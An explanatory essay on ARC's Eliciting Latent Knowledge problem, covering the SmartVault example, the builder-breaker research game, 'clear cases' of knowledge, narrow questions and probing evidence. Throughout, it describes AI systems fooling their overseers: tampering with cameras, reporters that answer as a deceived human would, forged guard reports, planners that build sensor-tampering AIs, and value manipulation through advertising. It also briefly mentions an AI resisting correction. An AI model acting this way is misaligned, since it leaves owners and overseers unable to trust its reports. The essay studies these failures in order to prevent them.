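# Eliciting latent knowledge through clear cases, without a definition of knowledge

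## The problem and the decision to leave knowledge undefined

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. A trained model can work out facts about the world and use them to do its task without stating them in its outputs. These facts are its latent knowledge. The problem is to train the model to report them when asked, even if nobody can check the answer.

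Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group working on the theory of alignment. ARC announced the report in *ARC's first technical report*, which LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, dates to 14 December 2021. The announcement describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

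ARC chose not to define what it means for a model to know something. Instead, it rejects any training method that yields a wrong answer in a case where the model obviously knows better. ARC's main example helps explain why someone might think this is enough.

### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It is full of sensors and actuators (locks, motors, and anything else a computer can move). An AI operates the actuators because the combinations of actions that stop a clever thief are too complicated for the owner to work out. The owner has a camera in the room.

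The system's central component is the predictor, a trained model. Given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, it forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People watch forecast footage and judge it, and another model learns to predict their judgements. A search then tries many action sequences and picks one whose forecast footage looks good.

Many action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so the owner can judge them only by how the outcome looks on camera. But the outcome also looks good on camera if a sequence puts a convincing fake on the pedestal, or feeds the camera a false picture while a thief takes the diamond. A search for sequences that look good on camera therefore doesn't favor those that keep the diamond safe over those that only make it look safe.

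The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible, but they don't want to depend on it. Extra sensors may stop helping once the plans are sophisticated enough, and it seems a bad sign if the owner has to keep buying equipment to protect the diamond from the security system. Sending a guard to look has the same problem, because the guard is one more sensor, and in the worst case the system incapacitates him and writes his report itself. The owner could also refuse to use systems that choose plans nobody understands, but if such systems work very well, somebody else will probably build them.

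ARC's preferred solution is to use what the predictor has already worked out. Suppose a thief tampers with the camera and then takes the diamond. To predict that the footage will still show a diamond, the predictor must have accounted for the tampering somewhere in its computation. The owner's question, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", is easy to understand, and an honest "no" is enough to reject the action sequence, even if the owner never learns how the thief did it.

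### Two reporters that training cannot tell apart

The designers add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. Training the reporter requires questions with reliable answers. The hard cases don't provide these, because the people labelling them would often be fooled.

The obvious method is to train the reporter on easy cases. A weak AI runs the vault, with plans that people can follow and attempts at tampering that are easy to spot. People write down what happened and train the reporter to match their answers, hoping it will keep answering honestly when the plans get harder. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first glance, because the predictor already has to develop an understanding of the situation, and translating that understanding into human language may be the most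 natural way to answer.

Unfortunately, another kind of reporter does just as well in training. To describe it, the paper assumes that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables such as "is the diamond in the room?" or "what is the voltage on this wire?", with arrows marking which variables depend on which. Given the early footage and the actions, the predictor computes probabilities for all the other variables, including the rest of the footage. The person who labels the cases reasons with a different Bayes net.

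ARC wants the reporter to be the direct translator, which turns the predictor's variables into the human ones. A person may have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" or "in a robber's pack", while the predictor has a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. To translate, the reporter searches the points for the diamond and checks which of the human options covers that spot.

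ARC fears a reporter called the human simulator. It takes only the early footage, the actions and the forecast footage from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

Let z be everything the predictor has inferred, v₁ the early footage, a the actions and v₂ the forecast footage. The direct translator computes some function T(z), and the human simulator computes H(v₁, a, v₂). Both match the human label on every training case. Here is how they answer "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" in a training case and in a case of tampering.

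| | Training case | Tampering case |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the vault | A weak AI whose plans people can follow | The full SmartVault system |
| What happens | A thief carries the diamond out in plain view | A thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a false picture |
| What the footage shows | An empty pedestal | The diamond on its pedestal |
| Direct translator | No | No |
| Human simulator | No | Yes |
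| Label a person would give | No (correct) | Yes (wrong) |

Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, which measures how badly its answers miss the labels. The two reporters have the same loss in the training column, so the data give no reason to expect one rather than the other. Any labelling mistake would give the human simulator the lower loss, because it reproduces the mistake and the direct translator doesn't. Christiano and colleagues set labelling mistakes aside for most of their argument. They don't claim that training would produce the human simulator, but it might, and then the search would again favour plans that fool the owner.

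### The builder and the breaker

This argument was a round of a game, and ARC does its research by playing it over and over. One player, the builder, proposes training methods. The other, the breaker, describes situations in which they fail. The round above went like this:

1. The builder proposes a method: train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker proposes a situation: the predictor and the person reason with different Bayes nets.
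3. The builder describes the reporter they hope to get in that situation, which is the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the method could produce instead, which is the human simulator.
5. The builder may contest the story. They can demand more detail, look for an inconsistency, or argue that the method would find the good reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument at step 5, the breaker has to find a new situation. If the breaker wins, the builder has to find a new method.

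The builder's method must work on a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, because such a predictor is logically and physically possible. The builder could object that no real model is this tidy. Christiano and colleagues agree that a real predictor would mix rules of thumb, correlations, deduction and probably other things nobody has thought of, but they would find it strange if a method worked on realistic, messy predictors and failed on this simple one.

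After the breaker wins, the builder proposes having a trusted person operate the vault, deliberately try to fool the people watching, and write the labels. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9 and labels the case as tampering. An onlooker who thought only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates the onlooker now gets the case wrong. The breaker answers with a better imitator, which reasons as well as it can within human concepts and so checks all hundred flaws. It matches the direct translator on everything a human operator could have planned, but it still misses an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

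Later rounds introduce AI assistants that help people learn more about the world, then penalties for reporters that are complicated, slow or inconsistent across inputs. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives a counterexample to each, with varying confidence, and describes its argument against consistency checks as very far from watertight.

Most of these moves are informal. A builder may say only "label the cases we're sure about", and the breaker attacks every possible interpretation of that. Either player must be able to be more precise if the other asks, much as a mathematician can leave a proof informal while expecting to be able to formalise it. If a counterexample fails when the breaker tries to make it precise, that suggests the breaker's intuition went too far.

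### Why one failure is enough

Under the worst-case standard, the breaker can rule out a method by finding one possible situation in which it fails, however unlikely that situation is.

ARC would like methods that keep working however large the models get and whatever they learn. It fears that a method that works on AI systems of roughly human ability may stop working soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. Any method that relies on the AI being unable to outsmart people carries this risk. The failures may be hard to study in advance, and clear warnings may not come until the danger is close, especially if AI progress is fast.

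Researchers can also try many methods on paper, using greatly simplified examples, in the time it takes to implement and test one. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK is possible.

Worst-case analysis still excludes some failures. A reporter that answers correctly until 2022 and then replies "banana" to every question also fits the training data, but *Eliciting latent knowledge* leaves it out because ordinary techniques for keeping models simple are expected to deal with it. A failure story also has to be coherent. Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, describes one that wasn't, in which an AI predicts the world by simulating every atom. The computer running the simulation is part of the world, so the simulation would have to contain itself in full detail, which is impossible. He dropped that version, but the difficulty came back when he supposed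 a cruder model that was still unfamiliar to people, and he continued to treat it as a real objection.

### What would count as a solution

Christiano and colleagues also write the problem down in a form that doesn't mention diamonds. Start with a model M that somebody has trained to make a loss L small. It could be forecasting video, predicting how people label images, or acting in the world for a reward. They call this the unaligned benchmark. A solution has to supply a modified model M⁺, with the same inputs and outputs plus the ability to answer a question Q in natural language, and a way of training it that takes a similar amount of computation. The trained M⁺ must meet three conditions:

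- It runs in similar time to M.
- When nobody asks it a question, its loss L is similar to M's.
- When somebody asks Q, it gives an answer A that it does not unambiguously "know" is worse than some other answer A′.

ARC sets requirements on speed and performance because it wants a method that people would use. If honesty made the system far slower or far worse at its job, people would be strongly tempted to run the original M instead.

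An answer can meet the condition without being true. If a thief fools the predictor as well as the owner, the reporter will answer that the diamond is safe without breaking the condition. The human simulator breaks it by giving that answer when the predictor's own computation reflects the theft. The two situations differ in whether the model knows about the theft, and the word "knows" appears in quotation marks in the problem statement.

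### Leaving "knows" alone

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* states that it has no formal definition of knowledge, and that a formal definition of the problem is unlikely until somebody has solved it. Until then, human judgement is the final arbiter, which the paper admits is unsatisfying.

The authors go ahead without a definition mainly because the cases now at issue don't require one. Suppose the vault is going to swap the diamond for a convincing fake. The predictor correctly forecasts footage of the fake, and the reporter answers that the real diamond is still in the room. They think people can recognise knowledge here without feeling very uncertain about whether it counts. They call such counterexamples crisp or unambiguous, and this report calls them "clear cases". A clear case is a described situation in which the question, its right answer and the predictor's knowledge of that answer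 are all beyond reasonable doubt. In a border case, somebody could fairly dispute the right answer or whether the predictor knows it.

According to Christiano and colleagues, every existing approach to ELK fails in clear cases, so these approaches can be rejected without settling the borderline ones. If researchers one day have a method whose only apparent failures are cases where people disagree about whether the AI really knew, ARC would consider that significant progress. ARC also lists some informal signs that a model knows something, which it treats as strong evidence when they all appear together, but not as a definition.

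They take the same approach to the direct translator. They have no general account of what its translating functions should do, or even of why such functions should exist for every predictor. Instead, they rely on examples in which the right translation is clear and leave the unclear ones for later.

In the comments under the forum copy of the Alignment Research Center's announcement, someone replying for ARC granted that "no ambiguity" had no precise definition either. They felt much better about using ARC's definitions to judge a particular counterexample than about treating them as formal definitions. They also conceded that the methodological point "isn't obvious", since precise definitions might help somebody solve the problem even if nobody needs them to reject today's methods, and the existing counterexamples might have defects that ARC hadn't recognised.

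### Before and around the report

Christiano had been working this way before the December report. *My research methodology*, which the report cites for essentially the same method, describes how he alternates between devising an alignment algorithm and looking for a plausible story about how it fails. He had a broader failure in mind there, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. One of his stories raises the same problem as SmartVault. In it, a model understands reality better than the people rating its forecasts, and the planner finds a way to hack the cameras so that they show a pleasing fiction.

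He acknowledged in *My research methodology* that the problem statement was "incredibly imprecise", starting with what makes a story plausible, and defended this by comparison with cryptography. Early in that field's modern history, he argued, the method could be described as telling a story about how someone learns something about your secret. Formal definitions such as semantic security, a standard for what an encrypted message may give away, gradually came out of that work. He granted that most of theoretical computer science moves past this stage quickly, and that nobody can ever specify a story about the world as completely as a graph. The ELK report narrowed the target to wrong answers to plain questions, which are much easier to recognise than deception in general.

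Christiano also gave a talk under the report's title. In the abstract, which Gerlach reproduces in the undated event notice *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano says he will argue that eliciting this knowledge would achieve much of what is needed to deploy powerful AI safely, even if it worked only in cases he calls "straightforward", in which the model's knowledge is hardly in question and is easy to explain to a person. This is a larger claim than the research game requires, since the game needs clear cases only to reject methods.

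## Choosing a question with an indisputable answer

To reject a training method, the breaker needs a wrong answer that nobody can reasonably defend. Some questions make this easier than others. "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" has a clear answer in most stories about thieves and cameras, but the breaker can tell stories in which even a fully informed person wouldn't know how to answer.

Christiano and colleagues list features that make a wrong answer hard to defend. Some are evidence that the predictor knows the answer is wrong, and the others are about the question and its competing answers.

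The question should be about something in the outside world, such as the location of a diamond. Questions about what the AI is "trying" to do, or whether it is "lying", don't qualify, because people could disagree about the answers even if they knew every physical fact. Cotra notes in the comments under the Alignment Research Center's announcement that the diamond's location still qualifies even if a robber used technology that the AI couldn't explain to anyone.

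The question should also mean the same thing in this case as in the training examples. Suppose the vault's staff used a glass copy in drills and called it "the diamond" when they labelled the footage. A reporter that later answers "yes" about a fake could be following their usage correctly, so the breaker would not have shown that the answer is wrong.

The two rival answers should be far apart. If the question asks for a quantity, the gap has to be large compared with both the uncertainty about the quantity and the vagueness of its definition. Suppose 1,000 litres of water have leaked into the vault. An estimate of 900 might only reflect a different view of whether the drains are part of the vault, but an estimate of zero can't be explained that way. Answers given as probabilities are also hard to judge. If the reporter gave the diamond a 10% chance of staying and it stays, that single outcome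 can't settle whether 10% was plainly a worse answer than 90%. Christiano and colleagues avoid this problem by having the predictor draw one complete scenario from the possibilities it models. The reporter then answers for that scenario, in which the diamond is either there or not.

Finally, the thing in question should have observable effects that people roughly understand. For example, they know that a diamond on a pedestal normally shows up on camera and that a stolen one doesn't. Other causes that they don't understand may also affect the footage.

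The people in the story don't need to be able to find out the answer. Xu wrote in the same comments that there is no ambiguity about whether the room contains a diamond, though there is ambiguity about whether a person could detect it from any set of observations. Another commenter, Ramana Kumar, objected that these seemed to be the same ambiguity. ARC replied that it's easy to construct examples in which the diamond clearly stayed or clearly didn't, but nothing a person could do would reveal which. In a simple toy universe, for example, the breaker can specify exactly which features of the world normally give rise to people's beliefs about diamonds, then check whether those features are present. The players can do this, unlike the characters, because they wrote the story.

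### The quick swap and the slow one

Even a good question can have a disputable answer in some situations. Christiano and colleagues contrast two robberies that a camera wouldn't catch. In one, a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs away with the real one. In the other, someone replaces the diamond's atoms one by one with new carbon atoms over many years. Suppose the reporter says in both cases that the diamond is still in the room.

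After the quick swap, the diamond is in the thief's pocket. Anyone who knew this would say that the reporter was wrong.

After the slow replacement, none of the original atoms are left, but an object with the same structure has stood on the pedestal the whole time, and there was no moment when the diamond left. One informed person might call it the same diamond with new atoms, and another might call the replacement a gradual theft. Because the builder can defend the reporter's answer in this case, only the quick swap counts against the method. The slow replacement would lead the two players to argue about the identity of physical objects instead of judging the training method.

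ARC calls the quick swap a central example of robbery, and it wants the breaker to use central examples. For now, this requirement barely limits the breaker. The human simulator gets the quick swap wrong too, so the breaker doesn't need the harder story.

### Asking why things look as they do

Some borderline cases become clear if the question changes. Christiano and colleagues show this with a version of the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after people replace all its planks.

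Suppose an AI models the world as constantly changing fundamental fields, so nothing in its model corresponds to a single lasting chair. At 7:06 somebody asks it, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" If nobody has touched the chair, the AI should answer yes. People explain why the chair at 7:06 looks just like the chair at 7:05 by saying it's the same chair, and in this case the explanation is right.

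Now suppose that someone secretly replaced the chair with an identical one at 7:05. It would be plainly wrong to answer that the same chair has been there all along and looks the same because nothing has happened to it. It looks the same because the intruder chose a good match. If the intruder instead replaces the chair one tiny piece at a time between 7:05 and 7:06, people may disagree about whether it is still the same chair, but "nothing has happened to it" is as wrong as before. The same question would work for the slowly replaced diamond. Whether it is "really" the original remains open, but we can't explain why it looks the same by saying that it was left alone.

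ARC treats a strawberry in a similar way. Someone asks an AI to make a strawberry on a plate from scratch, and it assembles one by means that no human understands. ARC wants the reporter to be right about where the object came from, but doesn't require a correct answer to "Is that really a strawberry?", because nobody has settled which arrangements of atoms count. It would be false to say that someone picked the object from a plant. "The atoms randomly coalesced" or "something beyond your ken happened" would be acceptable, since an owner who wanted a strawberry from a plant would know that this isn't one.

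The AI could also have made the plant, so the owner asks where the plant came from. An ordinary answer is that it grew from the seed of another strawberry plant. Without anyone having to define a strawberry by its atoms, the owner can keep asking about earlier plants until reaching one that existed before the AI did anything unusual, which nobody doubts was a strawberry plant.

The method depends on people already having an ordinary explanation, as the example of Bob shows. Alice asks Bob to pick a random number between 1 and 10, and he says "7". Unknown to anyone, tiny machines in his brain altered a neuron's electrical field in a way that led to this answer. ARC accepts "randomness" as the reporter's explanation because people had no better explanation for the 7, and they don't understand the detailed chemistry of neurons any better than that of tiny machines.

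Then Alice asks for the capital of France and Bob says "Paris". This time people can explain his answer by saying that he knows the capital and is inclined to answer honestly. That explanation corresponds to something in his brain, even though nobody knows exactly how the mechanism works. If someone had replaced that part of his brain with a machine that computes "Paris" and makes his neurons produce it, the explanation "because he learned the answer in school" would be plainly wrong.

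Miasma is the least useful of the border cases. An AI believes that invisible viruses cause flu, and the people overseeing it believe that miasma, a kind of bad air, does. ARC says it would never accept a story about miasma as a compelling counterexample, because the overseers' concept isn't rich enough for unambiguous statements. It still has a view about what a good reporter would do:

- Ten people fall ill after a party, and miasma is the overseers' only explanation for illnesses that cluster like this. The reporter should answer that miasma was present, because something real produces these clusters and "miasma" is their word for it.
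- A poisoner gets hold of the guest list and poisons everyone on it. The overseers see the same pattern and blame miasma. The reporter shouldn't, because the poisoner has only imitated the pattern.

In each example, people have an ordinary story about why things look the way they do, and the reporter has to distinguish that story from every other explanation. ARC thinks this distinction is what matters when a forecast shows people who look safe. The ordinary story is that an AI met their needs and working cameras recorded their normal lives. But the images might not come from the camera, or the camera might be pointed at a moving picture. The people could be automata, actors trained to seem happy, or the original people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. Any of these would look normal only because someone went to a lot of trouble to make it look that way. The reporter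 doesn't have to describe what happened instead, as long as it doesn't give the ordinary story when that story is false.

This doesn't get rid of vagueness. It's unclear, for example, whether "nothing" has happened to the chair if somebody has dusted it. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, worried about such cases. He argued that what counts as "the same diamond" depends partly on how people model the world, which causes trouble if anything is searching for the places where the details of their model matter. In reply, ARC granted that a question like "Did the diamond stay in the room?" can be ambiguous. ARC asks only that the AI never give an unambiguously bad answer, which is enough for rejecting training methods. Steiner's worry is stronger when people use the answers to choose plans, because a powerful search could find plans at the edge of what people can judge.

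### Why narrow questions might be enough

This leaves narrow questions, which people already understand and whose answers would be plain to anyone who knew what had happened. Christiano and colleagues would start with these questions in any case, and they suggest most readers focus on that reason for studying them. But they also think there's a good chance that narrow questions are all people need to deploy powerful AI safely. They compare a good future to the diamond in the vault. People can let their later, wiser selves answer the hard questions about what they want, if AI systems can protect them in the meantime.

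Set out premise by premise, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. It is relatively easy for an AI to keep people safe and fairly happy, even while it carries out complicated plans to gain influence and keep options open for them.
2. People are content for AI systems to wait until future humans have worked out what is good, and in the meantime to provide only the basics, as judged by current moral views.
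3. Whether people are safe is a narrow question. In a future that is going well, there's no doubt about whether people are alive, healthy and happy. If there is doubt, something has already gone wrong.
4. People who are safe can answer the harder questions later, or choose someone wiser to answer them.
5. The AI and the people involved can all do basic reasoning about the situation, at least as complicated as the reasoning in ARC's own report.

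If all five hold, an AI that honestly answers narrow questions can steer towards a good future without anyone first defining one.

The third premise partly answers Steiner. A planner can avoid futures in which the answer is doubtful and choose among those in which people are obviously fine, so it doesn't have to classify every strange arrangement of atoms.

The fourth premise relies on a procedure for delegating decisions. Suppose an AI is deciding whether to lock your door tonight. It can describe two versions of you tomorrow, one for each choice. You ask narrow questions about both and learn that one missed a meal, so you would rather hand your decisions to the other. The AI then predicts whom that person would choose from the futures it is considering, whom their choice would choose, and so on for many steps. It picks the action it predicts the last person in the chain would like. You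 only have to judge what happens to you over a day or so, but people later in the chain may understand things you don't.

Christiano and colleagues argue that an AI would barely need to predict the opinions of someone so far down the chain. It needs to know that future people will be unhappy if they end up without power, so it should keep them safe, gather resources for them, and wait to hear what they want. An unaligned AI competing for influence would have to reason similarly about its own future copies. If no AI can plan that far ahead, an aligned AI doesn't need to either in order to compete.

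Small mistakes at each link could also add up to a terrible outcome. ARC accepts this risk and points out that people already live with it, because their choices each day affect who they will be the next. The comparison seems fair for mistakes that people make on their own, but it is less reassuring if something much cleverer than they are is choosing what they see.

A later forum debate also questioned whether an honest answer would even locate the diamond. Suppose a plan permanently takes over all the sensors and feeds them whatever they would have recorded if the vault had done nothing. The predictor no longer needs to track the real diamond to forecast the footage. To save computation, it might use its one variable for the diamond's position to track the diamond in the false footage instead. The direct translator would read that variable and answer that the diamond is in the vault, even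 if a thief has taken it.

The owner can catch this plan by asking whether anyone has tampered with the sensors, because the predictor must know about the takeover to take its shortcut. But another plan might build a second AI, smarter than the predictor, which is sure to keep the footage looking fine. The predictor could foresee the footage without foreseeing how the second AI will manage it, just as you can predict that you'll lose to a chess champion without predicting the moves. The owner would now have to ask whether the plan builds an AI that could tamper with the sensors, and may need to ask still more questions after that.

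These stories don't show that the reporter is hiding something, since the predictor may not know where the diamond is. One participant replied that an AI can't betray anyone using facts it doesn't know. That argument is weaker if a separate planner chose the actions and knows more than the predictor. Asking why the footage looks normal would probably catch both plans, but only if the predictor still represents the reason somewhere. So the owner needs more than one well-chosen question and a predictor that has worked out the relevant facts.

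### The paperclip advertisement

Narrow questions work less well for manipulation that leaves no obvious trace. Suppose you watch a ten-second advertisement carefully chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. Five years later, you decide that paperclips are wonderful and devote your time to making them.

You were fed and healthy throughout, and no single day looked wrong. If an AI judges its actions by what your later self concludes, it will count this as a great success and have no incentive to warn you about the advertisement.

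Honest answers to narrow questions don't help here, because you don't understand how the advertisement affected you and its effect seems random to you. ARC was willing to let a reporter call Bob's "7" random, but the same leniency here hides a clever plan that works for reasons you can't follow. A virus that slowly changes your values could also affect you in ways you don't understand, as could a conversation with a skilled manipulator. Christiano and colleagues say that such cases are generally outside the scope of narrow questions and that the methods they explore probably couldn't handle a more ambitious version of the problem.

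The proposed remedy relies on this kind of manipulation being rare unless someone selects for it. Suppose you could have watched any of a thousand advertisements, and beforehand you had no strong preference among them. The AI predicts what you would come to think after each one. In 999 of these futures, you think a world devoted to paperclips would be pretty bad, and you love paperclips only in the future where you saw this particular advertisement. If the AI averages your later opinions over all the futures that looked equally good to you beforehand, your love of paperclips in that one future barely affects the result. This doesn't require you to know how the advertisement works, or even that anyone was manipulating you.

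This remedy is still mostly an idea. Christiano and colleagues say that formalizing it raises a lot of complications, and they call it their current best guess.

Comparing an advertisement with the alternatives is easiest when your own AI is choosing it, because your AI is already considering them. If somebody else's AI chose it, yours has to work out what that AI might have done instead. Your AI may know that an opponent exists but be unable to reconstruct any of the options it considered. This is harder with several opponents. If two AIs are both trying to push you towards paperclips, and your AI imagines a different choice by only one of them, the other still succeeds and your opinion doesn't change. ARC hopes to vary all their decisions at once. Even with a solution for narrow questions, it isn't clear that anyone could get an AI to give such answers, and ARC thinks it fairly plausible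 that this will remain an open problem.

Your own AI might also find it easier to make your future self contented than to gather the resources you'll need. ARC would try to prevent this by having people in one possible future judge a different one, so the AI gains nothing by making the people in a future easy to please. The judges may have different preferences from the people whose lives they judge, and ARC leaves this complication open.

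Sometimes the unusual future is the good one. Imagine that people stay sane over the long run only if they breathe air of the usual composition and pressure, and that small changes slowly damage their thinking without any symptom an observer would notice. An AI that considers many atmospheres will find that people go mad in most of them. If it applies the reasoning that worked on the advertisement, it will treat madness as the normal result of careful thought and sanity as the exception. ARC proposes trusting the average unless there is a good argument against it, such as that one of the atmospheres is the closest to the conditions people are adapted to. The AI therefore needs some judgement about which changes in people's surroundings are dangerous, as well as a way of comparing futures.

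Good arguments are unusual too, and Wei Dai asked in the comments why the method wouldn't filter out a friend's good argument for changing your values along with the marketer's bad one. ARC replied that it would. If all went well, the method would remove anything in the environment that significantly changes your values, unless you specifically want it. You can say which arguments you want to hear, but if you can't tell whether your friend is helping or manipulating you, the method won't help you find out. As precautions, ARC suggested that people could reflect separately until they are wise enough to judge whom to listen to, or talk only to those they trust. They could also commit early to not using powerful AI advisers, though ARC added that the time for such commitments "rapidly approaches and passes".

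## Showing that the predictor knows the answer

A reporter can answer a good question wrongly without hiding anything, because the predictor may never have worked out what happened. Christiano and colleagues therefore give the breaker three things to argue:

1. The model understands the question.
2. Its answer is plainly wrong.
3. It knows that its answer is wrong.

The second mostly depends on choosing the question and the situation well. For the first, ARC considers it enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. For example, it should be able to predict whether they would say the diamond was still in the room if it had rolled under a cabinet, or if someone had ground it to dust. A model that can predict these answers can hardly misunderstand "Is the diamond still in the room?"

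The third is harder. ARC thinks a model most likely knows that an event happened when it denies the event but correctly predicts what people will observe afterward. In ARC's example of the convincing fake, the predicted footage is right because of the swap that the reporter denies.

But the two outputs are consistent. Anyone would expect footage of a diamond if the diamond had stayed, so a predictor that missed the swap would have given the same forecast. To rule this out, the breaker has to say something about how the predictor arrived at its forecast.

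Three of the seven signs in ARC's informal list are about the question and its rival answers, and the other four are about the predictor. ARC states these four without examples. The vault examples below are made up for this report. In each, one of the four signs is missing, which weakens the argument that the predictor knew.

### Language and relevance

One sign that the AI knows the answer is that it understands everything relevant about how people use the words. It can predict what they would say about hypothetical cases and about how the fact in question affects what they see. If correct answers lowered its loss, it would also give them whenever people could work out the answer themselves.

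Suppose a predictor has learned only from silent footage of the vault. It tracks the diamond through every theft and uses this to make its forecasts. Someone adds a reporter and trains it on a few dozen questions, after which it labels a glass copy "the diamond". The predictor has distinguished the copy from the original, but the reporter may have learned that "diamond" means whatever sparkles on the pedestal. The builder can fairly attribute the wrong answer to a gap in the reporter's vocabulary.

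The human simulator can only imitate people if it has a detailed model of how they use the word "diamond", so not knowing how they use it can't explain its wrong answers.

ARC also looks for a fact that matters to the loss, meaning that the best output depends on the fact and that changing the fact would greatly change the losses of different outputs. The diamond's location easily meets this condition, since it normally determines what the camera shows.

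The question "Is there a coin under the pedestal?" doesn't pass, although it is clear and anyone could check the answer by lifting the pedestal. If the coin never affects the footage, no feature of the predictor can lower the loss by tracking it, so a wrong answer is best explained by ignorance. For the same reason, this example also lacks the two signs described below.

It isn't always obvious which facts matter for prediction. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, argue that working out whether the text is true helps the model do this, because falsehoods tend to occur together. They used a collection of news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event mentioned had happened. About 2.1% of the mentions were certainly false. If falsehoods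 were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09%. A model that detects one falsehood can therefore predict the rest of the article slightly better.

They worked out the size of the gain for a toy language. Each example states two facts, such as the capital of France and Churchill's nationality. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise both are random draws from a set of N possible attributes. Suppose a model has memorised all the facts and is about to predict the second attribute. Its average loss, for large N, depends on whether it has worked out which kind of example it is reading:

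- If it has, it loses nothing on correct examples and ln N on random ones, for an average of (1 − ρ) ln N.
- If it hasn't, it must spread its bets, and its average loss is (1 − ρ) ln N + H(ρ), where H(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ).

The difference is H(ρ), the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ρ. It is about 0.69 when half the examples are correct and about 0.06 when 99% are.

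Ravfogel and colleagues also show how a very small network gets this gain. After reading the first fact, the network combines the attribute it predicted with the one given. If they match, parts of the internal vector cancel, which shortens it. A later step rescales every vector to the same length, which amplifies what remains and makes the network more confident about the second fact. If they don't match, the network rates the correct second attribute no higher than the strongest alternative. So the network has a feature that separates true statements from false ones and lowers the loss. "True" here means only that the attribute is the usual one for that subject in the training data, so a popular myth would count as true.

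The same feature also appeared when every training example was correct. In that case ρ = 1 and H(ρ) = 0, so telling truth from falsehood could not reduce the training loss. A model can evidently track a fact even when doing so doesn't help it in training, though when the network also learned where to direct its attention, it learned to ignore the first fact and failed on false examples.

### A feature that does some work

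ARC's next sign is therefore that some feature of the AI's computation is robustly correlated with the fact, and that this correlation causes the AI to get a lower loss.

Suppose the predictor has a component, inherited from an earlier project, that computes the weight on the pedestal and tracks the diamond perfectly. A different part of the network produces the forecast footage by extending the last few frames, and it doesn't use the weight. Deleting the weight component would therefore leave every forecast the same. A breaker who pointed to this component could show that the predictor contained the information, but not that the predictor had relied on it.

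This happens in real networks. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the models only on past-tense sentence pairs, so that tense couldn't help with the task. They then trained a probe, a small separate classifier that reads a network's internal state, to tell whether a sentence was in the past or present tense. The probe was right 78–83% of the time for these models, compared with 50% for guessing and 80–83% for models trained on the same number of ordinary sentence pairs.

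Much of this information came from ready-made word representations that the researchers started training with. When they started with random ones instead, accuracy on tense fell to 60–63%, still above chance. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) makes the same distinction between information that researchers can extract from a network and information that influences its behaviour.

A feature can also influence the predictor's output and still track the wrong thing. ARC worries that someone looking for a "there is a diamond" neuron might find a "people think there is a diamond" neuron instead, which could help the predictor forecast what people will do. The two agree whenever the camera can be trusted, but differ when a theft is hidden. This is presumably why ARC asks for a robust correlation, since a feature that stops tracking the diamond when people are fooled is no evidence that the predictor knows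 about the theft. ARC suggests that researchers might tell such neurons apart by how they relate to other neurons.

### A gain on this particular input

A feature can be accurate and useful in general but miss tonight's theft, so the last sign is about this particular case. The breaker keeps the model's output fixed and compares its loss in the real world, where the reporter's answer is wrong, with its loss in some counterfactual world where that answer would have been better. The real-world loss should be significantly lower, and the feature from the previous sign should be the reason.

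The numbers in this example are also made up for this report. A thief tampers with the camera and takes the diamond. The predictor has given a probability of 0.95 to footage of the diamond and 0.05 to footage of an empty pedestal. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the camera shows. The camera shows the diamond, so the loss is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. If the camera had shown an empty pedestal, the loss would have been −ln 0.05, or about 3.0.

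The reporter's answers, that nobody tampered with the camera and that the diamond is still there, are both wrong. To test either answer, the breaker has to imagine a world in which that answer would be right, and there is more than one such world.

| Wrong answer | World in which it would be right | Footage | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody tampered with the camera" | The thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera alone | Empty pedestal | 3.0 |
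| "Nobody tampered with the camera" | No thief comes | Diamond | 0.05 |
| "The diamond is still there" | No thief comes | Diamond | 0.05 |
| "The diamond is still there" | The thief tampers with the camera, but a guard stops him before he reaches the diamond | Diamond | 0.05 |
| "The diamond is still there" | A prankster leaves the diamond alone and makes the camera show an empty pedestal | Empty pedestal | 3.0 |

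If the breaker removes the tampering but keeps the theft, the loss rises from 0.05 to 3.0. The predictor did much better because someone tampered with the camera, so the question about tampering passes. The question fails if the breaker also removes the theft.

The question about the diamond fails the test in the two most natural counterfactuals. The thief tried to make the footage look the same whether or not the diamond was there, so a forecast of that footage has the same loss either way. A breaker determined to pass the test could use the prankster, but the loss in that world is high only because the camera shows something false, which has no bearing on whether the predictor knew where the diamond was.

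ARC asks for "some kind of counterfactual" but doesn't specify which, so the breaker has to choose one and defend it. This is easier for questions about why the footage looks normal than for questions about the diamond itself.

Even the first row doesn't prove that the predictor knew about the tampering. A predictor might have a good feature for detecting tampering, which usually improves its forecasts, but tonight the thief uses a method the feature misses. The predictor then forecasts an uneventful night and assigns probability 0.95 to footage showing the diamond. It is right by luck, and it gets the same losses as a predictor that worked out the thief's whole plan.

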